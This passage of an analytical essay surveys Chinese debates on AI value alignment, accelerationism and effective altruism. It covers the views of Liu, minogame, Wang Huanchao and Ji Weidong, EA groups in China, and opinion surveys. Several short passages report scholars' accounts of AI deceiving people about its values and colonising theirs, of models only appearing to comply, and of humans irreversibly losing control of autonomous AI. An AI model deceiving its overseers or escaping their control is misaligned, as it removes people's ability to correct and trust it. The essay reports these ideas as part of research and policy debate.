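GPT-4 followed its summary with objections, which minogame thought better written than the blogger's own. The main objection was that people who disagree about many things can still share basic principles, and that designers can let a system adapt to different cultures within them. In *人工智能价值对齐的目标* ("The goal of AI value alignment"), Gan Huaming and Peng Zeyu (2026) propose "natural justice" as the shared principle and define it through game theory. An agent should treat similar dealings with the same parties as rounds of one game that repeats indefinitely. It should cooperate in the first round and afterwards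 reward cooperation and punish betrayal, but make amends if it was the one that betrayed. Gan and Peng reach this rule in three ways: by looking for an overlapping consensus across the world, by imagining people who choose principles without knowing their own place in society, and by a thought experiment about social choice.

The rule is much more definite than a list of admirable words, but it covers only part of morality. It specifies how to treat a partner who can return a favour, and is little help with those who cannot, or with questions such as whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying.

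Xu Yingjin, in *"人机对齐问题"对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The philosophical challenge the alignment problem poses to DeepSeek"), tries to avoid choosing between values by their content. Xu argues that people's preconceptions reflect their cultures and that AI should protect the harmless ones. For Xu, a preconception becomes a bias when someone clings to it despite striking counterexamples. Xu thinks large language models cannot apply this test because they reproduce behaviour without the right processes behind it, and that applying it would take a different kind of AI. The test works better for factual prejudices than for moral disagreements, where the two sides may not agree on what counts as a counterexample.

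Minogame's own criticism is that Liu never settled what "alignment" meant. The blogger describes six levels:

- programs that follow rules people wrote
- opaque models whose answers people can explain and control
- human-like behaviour
- behaviour that resembles reasoning
- a fully rational entity
- a superhuman intelligence, which would have to explain itself to people

The second level includes making answers fit the ethical views of the rule-makers, and Liu's question about whose values to use is hard to answer there. The third includes stopping a model from inventing facts, which people with very different moral views all want. Minogame also thought existing models would stall at the fourth level, but this technical forecast has held up much less well than the classification.

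### Who makes the rules

Liu's other main argument was that only humans should make rules. If designers get machines to follow human rules, he argued, people may find it convenient to arrange their lives so that the machines can follow those rules, and society may gradually adapt to the machines. Liu wanted people to control AI's development and stop any direction likely to harm them. On self-driving cars, he thought who took responsibility for an accident mattered more than how the car resolved an ethical dilemma. GPT-4 replied that alignment keeps decisions in human hands, because a well-designed system asks for guidance when it is unsure. This reply describes the aim of alignment, but Liu was worried about how convenience would affect people regardless of what designers intended.

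Minogame agreed with the conclusion but was more suspicious of the humans. The blogger argued that the people writing rules for AI would cause chaos long before the machines did, and cited certain Chinese draft regulations as an example. Minogame also worried that public authorities might give up people's privacy in the name of efficiency, and that censorship and schooling might adapt to language models so quickly that people would have to adjust too. Minogame defended alignment against Liu but also wanted Chinese AI to move faster. The blogger proposed shielding developers who had tried to align their models from excessive liability, with an insurance scheme compensating for harm, so that they could concentrate on improving the models. Minogame also wanted regulators to drive out technically weak companies and stop endlessly updating word lists.

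Several scholars have since developed the worry about people adapting to machines. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, call it "reverse value alignment" and describe three stages: AI deceives people about its values, people hand over authority, and AI's values colonise theirs. They propose treating humans and AI as two subjects in balance. Xia Yonghong, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Yang Qingfeng and Zhou Ying (2024), in *Superintelligence*, suggest a contract between people and superintelligent machines, and would consider the machines' fate as well as humanity's. All three proposals respond to Liu's problem, but Liu, who wanted rule-making kept for humans, would have reason to reject them. A contract also works only if the stronger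 party keeps it, and ensuring that it does is very close to the problem of alignment.

Liu's article, as GPT-4 summarises it, is weakest where it suggests that the conflict at OpenAI might have been a clever publicity stunt. Three directors lost their seats over it, which makes a stunt unlikely. Although Liu doubted alignment, he was not indifferent to superintelligence. A year later he was listed as a co-publisher of Fudan University's *ASI* (2025), which treats superintelligence as an increasingly urgent practical problem and admits that this is a minority view.

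### Wang Huanchao's change of mind

In 2024 Wang published an article defending value alignment, which he thought people should judge as a developing field. He withdrew that defence in a 2026 essay, which Zilan Qian published in an AI translation. By then the superalignment team no longer existed, and Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, had reached a $32 billion valuation without releasing a product. Wang concluded that the idea itself was flawed.

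Wang's first argument resembles Liu's but draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. He argues that liberty, equality, security and other ultimate values have no common measure, so no calculation can settle the conflicts between them. Yet in a standard training method, people score a model's answers, which compresses their ethical judgements into a set of preferences. Next, Wang asks who authorised a few private companies on the American West Coast to act for humanity, and calls what they do "value ghostwriting". Finally, he argues that values also pass from machines to people, because AI systems talk to hundreds of millions of people and change what they regard as good writing or a proper answer.

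Wang calls the result "alignment theatre", comparing it to airport checks that reassure passengers without stopping terrorists. Wang sees publicity in the whole field, while Liu had suspected it only in a single event. Qian notes that Chinese commentators very commonly see safety commitments as a way to make money, and that people elsewhere do too.

Wang proposes deliberation in place of alignment. Companies would disclose who drafted their models' values, which groups took part and how they resolve conflicts. They would also publish auditable records of their spending on alignment. Researchers outside engineering would study how AI changes people. Wang would also drop "superintelligence" and "AGI" from public debate and focus on problems people can already observe.

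The objection about ghostwriting is strong, and the demand for disclosure would be reasonable even if the rest of the essay were wrong. But it does not follow that alignment is a pseudo-concept. Even if a representative assembly agreed on what an AI system should do, engineers would still have to make the system do it, and would need a way to tell whether it was only appearing to comply. Bostrom's paperclip machine, which Wang mentions, is dangerous under almost any set of human values. A company's decision to close a team also does not show that the problem the team worked on was unreal.

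Some of Wang's figures are hard to check. For instance, he says a paper from Stanford and MIT found that aligned models did 8.3% to 14.7% worse on certain reasoning and planning tasks, but he doesn't give its title. Qian wonders whether this concern about cost is particularly Chinese, because Chinese laboratories have less money and computing power to spare. She also thinks Wang is too harsh on alignment researchers, and doubts that governments can wait for evidence of harm when AI moves faster than policy.

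### Accelerationism as a "Washington Consensus 2.0"

Ji Weidong's June 2026 article in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century criticises the other side. Ji contrasts accelerationism with the strict regulation of AI research, which he calls normativism, and says legal theorists have neglected accelerationism. The title asks whether accelerationism is the digital age's "Washington Consensus 2.0". The original Washington Consensus was a package of free-market policies that Washington-based institutions urged on developing countries from about 1990.

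Ji's argument concerns the "Dark Enlightenment" of Nick Land and the American programmer and blogger Curtis Yarvin, which rejects democratic equality and would have a chief executive run the state like a company, with technology entrepreneurs in the leading roles. Ji thinks Donald Trump's second administration put part of this into practice, beginning with Musk's Department of Government Efficiency in January 2025. He sees at least some influence from e/acc in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, in its legislative framework of March 2026, and in a House bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years.

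The evidence for Yarvin's influence is fairly good, since Vice-President J. D. Vance has publicly praised his ideas. The link to e/acc is weaker, because Verdon's movement and Yarvin's are different, and an administration might oppose AI regulation because companies lobbied against it or because it feared falling behind China. The Senate removed the ban on state regulation from the House bill. Ji also acknowledges in a note that American agencies grew uneasy and began to intervene after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model showed in April 2026 how well it could find software flaws.

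Ji describes a movement at the height of its power. Seven months earlier, Noys had written that the passions of accelerationism had faded, but he was referring to people who hoped technology would take society beyond capitalism. Ji is writing about investors and officials who have no such hope.

In 2024 Chen and Wu presented acceleration as one of two opinions within the industry to be balanced. For Ji, it has become a question of who holds power in the United States. His own concern is that law cannot keep up with technology. At Tech Week Shanghai in 2026, he argued that technology was rapidly outpacing the institutions meant to govern it, according to the United Nations University.

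Ji's article leaves open whether the comparison with the Washington Consensus holds. That consensus mattered because other countries came under pressure to adopt it, but nearly all of Ji's examples are from within the United States. The ideas did not all come from Washington either. Ji reports that Land and Yarvin admired Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai for their efficient authoritarian government, and suggests that Land, after moving to Shanghai, saw its skyscrapers and smart-city projects as a way out of Western modernity.

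## Whether Chinese founders and commentators adopted either identity

People count here as adopting an identity if they call themselves by its label or join the movement, but not if they only hold similar views. A few small groups in mainland China and Hong Kong adopted effective altruism in this sense. Some founders and scientists expressed views close to those of one or both American movements, but the evidence doesn't show that they used either label or joined either movement.

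### Founders and engineers

Li Bojie, whose post on the board crisis blamed a shortage of chips, came fairly close to accelerationism. He left Huawei in 2023 and co-founded Logenic AI, a start-up that made AI agents, which are programs that can plan and carry out tasks. On 21 December 2023, a week after the death of the computer scientist Tang Xiao'ou, Li told fellow university alumni that he hoped everyone could one day have a digital avatar and live forever in the digital world. He said his company was doing "exactly the opposite of what Sam Altman said". Altman wanted AI to be a tool, while Li wanted it to become more like a person and eventually a form of digital life.

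Li gave a shorter version of the talk at a Zhihu salon on 6 January 2024. In *The Next Stop for Generative AI*, he said his model was Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*, who sorts the hero's emails but also has memories and feelings. He thought digital life would end the scarcity of time because, for example, a celebrity's avatar could talk to every fan individually. He also quoted Musk's remark that humans are the boot loader for AI, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Li called this "a bit extreme", but thought future AI might far exceed human abilities.

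A supporter of e/acc could have agreed with most of this. But Li never uses the label in the Zhihu talk or discusses whether to speed AI up or slow it down. He disagrees with Altman about what AI should be, not how fast to build it. His view suited a company trying to make its agents more lifelike.

Li came closest to Guillaume Verdon's views in an October 2024 podcast interview, *R&D Positions Must Embrace AI, Then Spend the Remaining Time Doing Experiments*. He called AI the most feasible way to spread human civilisation into space, because chips would survive there better than bodies, and asked why chips could not be "another form of life". He drew on the science-fiction writer Liu Cixin's complaint that people were promised the stars and got Facebook. Verdon had likewise feared that humanity would remain stuck on one planet, but Li did not want AI to replace people on Earth.

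Others in the industry wanted speed in order to compete. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), a translation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, records a panel discussion held in Beijing that March. Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner ByteDance, had thought the company's video generator was better than its rivals until OpenAI demonstrated Sora in February. His first feeling, he said, was that "we needed to do things quickly". He added that if AI was an arms race, OpenAI was a step ahead and everyone else was trying to catch up. His reason for hurrying applies to a company that is behind, whereas Verdon's argument would apply just as much to the leader.

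Chinese founders also had good reasons to avoid grand statements. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (June 2026), the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang contrasts them with American executives who talk as if they were designing a civilisation. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews. Wang Xingxing, head of the robot maker Unitree, says in every interview that he builds humanoid robots because they make money. Yaqiu Wang attributes this modesty to experience. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view for five years after criticising financial regulators, and the authorities recently stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta.

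If she is right, a founder's silence reveals very little about what he believes. Silence in a small set of public texts is also weak evidence that nobody in the wider industry adopted a label. Support for e/acc is particularly easy to miss because its supporters usually showed their allegiance in online profiles. A developer in Shenzhen could have added "e/acc" to a pseudonymous account on Twitter, which China blocks, without any journalist noticing.

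Foreign analysts have sometimes applied the word "accelerationist" to China. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* uses it to describe Beijing's AI strategy and reports that Chinese experts blame the strategy for wasteful competition between provinces. This is an outsider's description of a government policy, so it does not count as anyone adopting the identity.

### Scientists who warned about extinction

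Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, gave the strongest warning at the Beijing panel. He said he had heard at a closed meeting that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment went on safety. He asked whether the AI field should therefore spend 10% or 15% on safety, "because this technology may also lead to human extinction".

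Yet Zhang was also the panel's most enthusiastic believer in building larger models. He said that people who expected this approach to stop working soon were not real practitioners, and recommended an interview on the subject with Yang Zhilin, chief executive of the start-up Moonshot AI. When an audience member asked about Altman's plan to spend seven trillion dollars on chips, Zhang called the figure a reasonable prediction of what AGI might cost. In the terms of November 2023, he sounded like a doomer on one question and an accelerationist on another, but he did not treat the two views as conflicting.

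Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the government, was also on the panel. He said the government's task was to promote development and regulate risk together, like two wheels, and called for a global system to prevent AI risks. He and the other panellists had recently attended a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists drafted a statement on red lines AI should not cross.

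Xue went further two months later. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* on 20 May, Xue and 24 other experts warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, which could end in humanity's "marginalization or extinction". The group included two other scholars connected with Tsinghua, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, more than twice Zhang Hongjiang's figure. They also wanted governments to write rules in advance that would tighten automatically if AI reached certain capability levels and relax if progress slowed.

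None of the panellists mentioned effective altruism or e/acc. Zhang Hongjiang drew his argument from nuclear engineering. The Science paper drew on the regulation of medicines, finance and nuclear energy, and on aviation, where companies must show that a product is safe before they sell it. A person can accept these comparisons without being a longtermist. Signing the paper did not make anyone an effective altruist, although some effective altruists would have welcomed all its recommendations.

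These scientists were part of a wider change. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, reported in August that people in Chinese AI had significantly changed how they viewed and discussed safety over the previous two years. Concern about advanced AI was therefore growing among Chinese experts while Chinese news coverage presented it as the peculiar belief of an American movement.

### Effective altruist groups

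Some people in China joined effective altruism, though probably not many. *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem* (Siddiqui, Lau et al., 2023) lists the movement's groups in the region as of around October 2023. Hong Kong had a city group founded in 2015, with five core organisers and about 200 people on its Slack channel. Since 2020, 107 people had taken its introductory course, and between 8 and 20 came to its regular social events. The only group listed for mainland China was the China Global Priorities Group, which met remotely. The list is incomplete because some organisations asked to be left out.

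One mainland group did describe its work to foreign donors, but anonymously. In an undated final report on the funding site Manifund, ChineseEA Communities wrote that it had published a good deal of material in Chinese and held more than ten events, typically with about 50 people each. It described its community as small and just starting to form.

The group had asked for $70,000 and received $3,934, but this does not measure its support in China, because most of its money came from wealthy individuals there, according to Manifund's *EA Community Building Initiative in China*. The group explained that Chinese organisations were better off without visible links to foreign platforms, and said it was quite open about its work on Chinese ones. It aimed to build a local movement inspired by effective altruism and heavily adapted to China. The organisers had attended effective altruism conferences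 and received the movement's grants, and they clearly adopted the identity. The people who came to their events may not have, since they may have known the ideas only in their local form.

Effective altruists kept their movement in China small partly by choice. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a post on the movement's forum, notes that a 2018 guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours warned of the risks of building a broad community there. The post recommends careful translation over mass publicity, and says that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, both about dangers to humanity, had already appeared in Chinese. One donor to the anonymous group that wrote the post thought this caution had held the movement back, and blamed a single "speculative, outdated" post by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours.

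Some engineers followed the debate without joining either side. *Topology of "China AI"*, a newsletter interview, introduces H, an engineer who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies and argues with people on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. Many of its members fear AI, but some people go there to disagree with them.

### Explanations for the low uptake

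Chinese supporters of rapid AI development had little to gain from the e/acc label, and people worried about AI had little opportunity to build a movement. The reason one identity was absent may not explain the absence of the other.

E/acc's identity depends on having opponents, since "decel" makes sense as an insult only where somebody is trying to slow AI down. Chinese companies faced no campaign comparable to the one in the United States. Yaqiu Wang writes that American AI companies came under pressure from groups including labour unions, digital rights groups, environmentalists, parents and public-interest lawyers. She argues that the Chinese state has dismantled the independent organisations that might have done the same, and that the resulting quiet should not be mistaken for consent. She concedes that people can complain about job losses and scams, especially if they frame their complaints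 as calls for responsible governance. Her account explains the lack of a campaign against AI better than it explains the size of effective altruism in China, since effective altruism is mostly not a protest movement. But the anonymous group's reluctance to show its foreign links suggests that politics affected effective altruists as well.

The Chinese state also decides whether to speed up or restrain AI development, the question that divided the Americans. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as cycling between control and growth, depending on how leaders rate China's technology against its rivals' and on how the economy is doing. A founder who wanted faster development would do better to persuade officials than to start a movement. This seems the best explanation for the absence of prominent Chinese accelerationists, since it would hold even if every founder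 privately agreed with Verdon.

Public optimism is a more popular explanation. The best-known evidence for it is a survey of 47 countries, in which 69% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026), which reports these figures, suggests that people in China may be optimistic because AI is visible in everyday life and mostly free to use, officials promote it, and rapid modernisation has accustomed them to technology that improves their lives. The article also mentions censorship of posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and signs that both the public and the government are becoming more cautious.

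Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, ran the survey at the University of Melbourne, which funded it with the accounting firm KPMG. They questioned more than 48,000 people. The samples represented each country's adults by age, gender and region, according to Human Resources Online's *New global study reveals high public adoption of AI across 47 countries*. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, so it began a year after the board crisis. China is also less unusual than it looks beside America, since 57% of people in emerging economies across the survey trusted AI, against 39% in advanced ones.

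In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's summary for China (2025), only 10% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, but 67% were concerned about negative outcomes and 63% wanted regulation. The most useful figure for explaining the lack of a movement is the 69% who thought existing safeguards sufficient. Across all the countries surveyed, only 43% thought current laws adequate. People have less reason to organise against a danger they believe the government has under control. Some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise the government, and none were asked whether AI should develop faster or slower.

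Opinion on social media was less contented. In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Zhang Bei (2025) used software to sort 20,037 posts about AI ethics by topic and emotion. The posts appeared on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, between August 2023 and January 2025, a period that includes the whole OpenAI debate. Institutions mostly promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users posted satire and expressed outrage and anxiety about misinformation, plagiarism and authorship. A campaign about cheating with AI drew 2.3 billion views.

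Zhang Bei also found that posts raising "existential or justice-oriented concerns" received up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts in line with official policy. That category combines existential worries with complaints about unfairness, so the finding does not show that Weibo users feared extinction. Accounts with a gold badge, which Weibo gives to popular individuals, averaged 117.95 likes per post, and accounts with the blue badge of an organisation averaged 16.09. The ratio between those averages is also 7.3, so the difference in engagement may only reflect that popular people get more likes than institutions. The study also covers only posts that survived moderation. It does show that many Chinese users were unhappy about AI, mostly over harms they could already see, which were not effective altruists' main concern.

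The fear of falling behind helps explain how this unhappiness can coexist with the survey results. In Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, published in May 2026, Zilan Qian traces the fear to the market reforms of the 1990s. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers in state enterprises had lost their jobs, while people on the southern coast were growing rich. People learned to treat each change as unstoppable and rush to join it, an attitude the anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the "last bus" mentality. In 2023, Qian writes, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses because they were terrified of becoming obsolete. Such people may well tell a pollster that AI is beneficial, and Qian argues that the usual questions cannot separate enthusiasm from anxiety. openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* makes a similar argument about the country as a whole, citing memories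 of poverty and national humiliation.

Qian supports her history well, but she links it to present attitudes mainly by analogy and reports no survey designed to test that link. The desire to catch up doesn't easily explain the absence of e/acc, because on its own it should have made an American movement for going faster attractive. The explanation is more convincing when combined with the belief that nobody can stop the change. The slogan "accelerate or die" is meant for people who might choose to slow down, and the people who paid for those courses did not think that they or anyone else had that choice.
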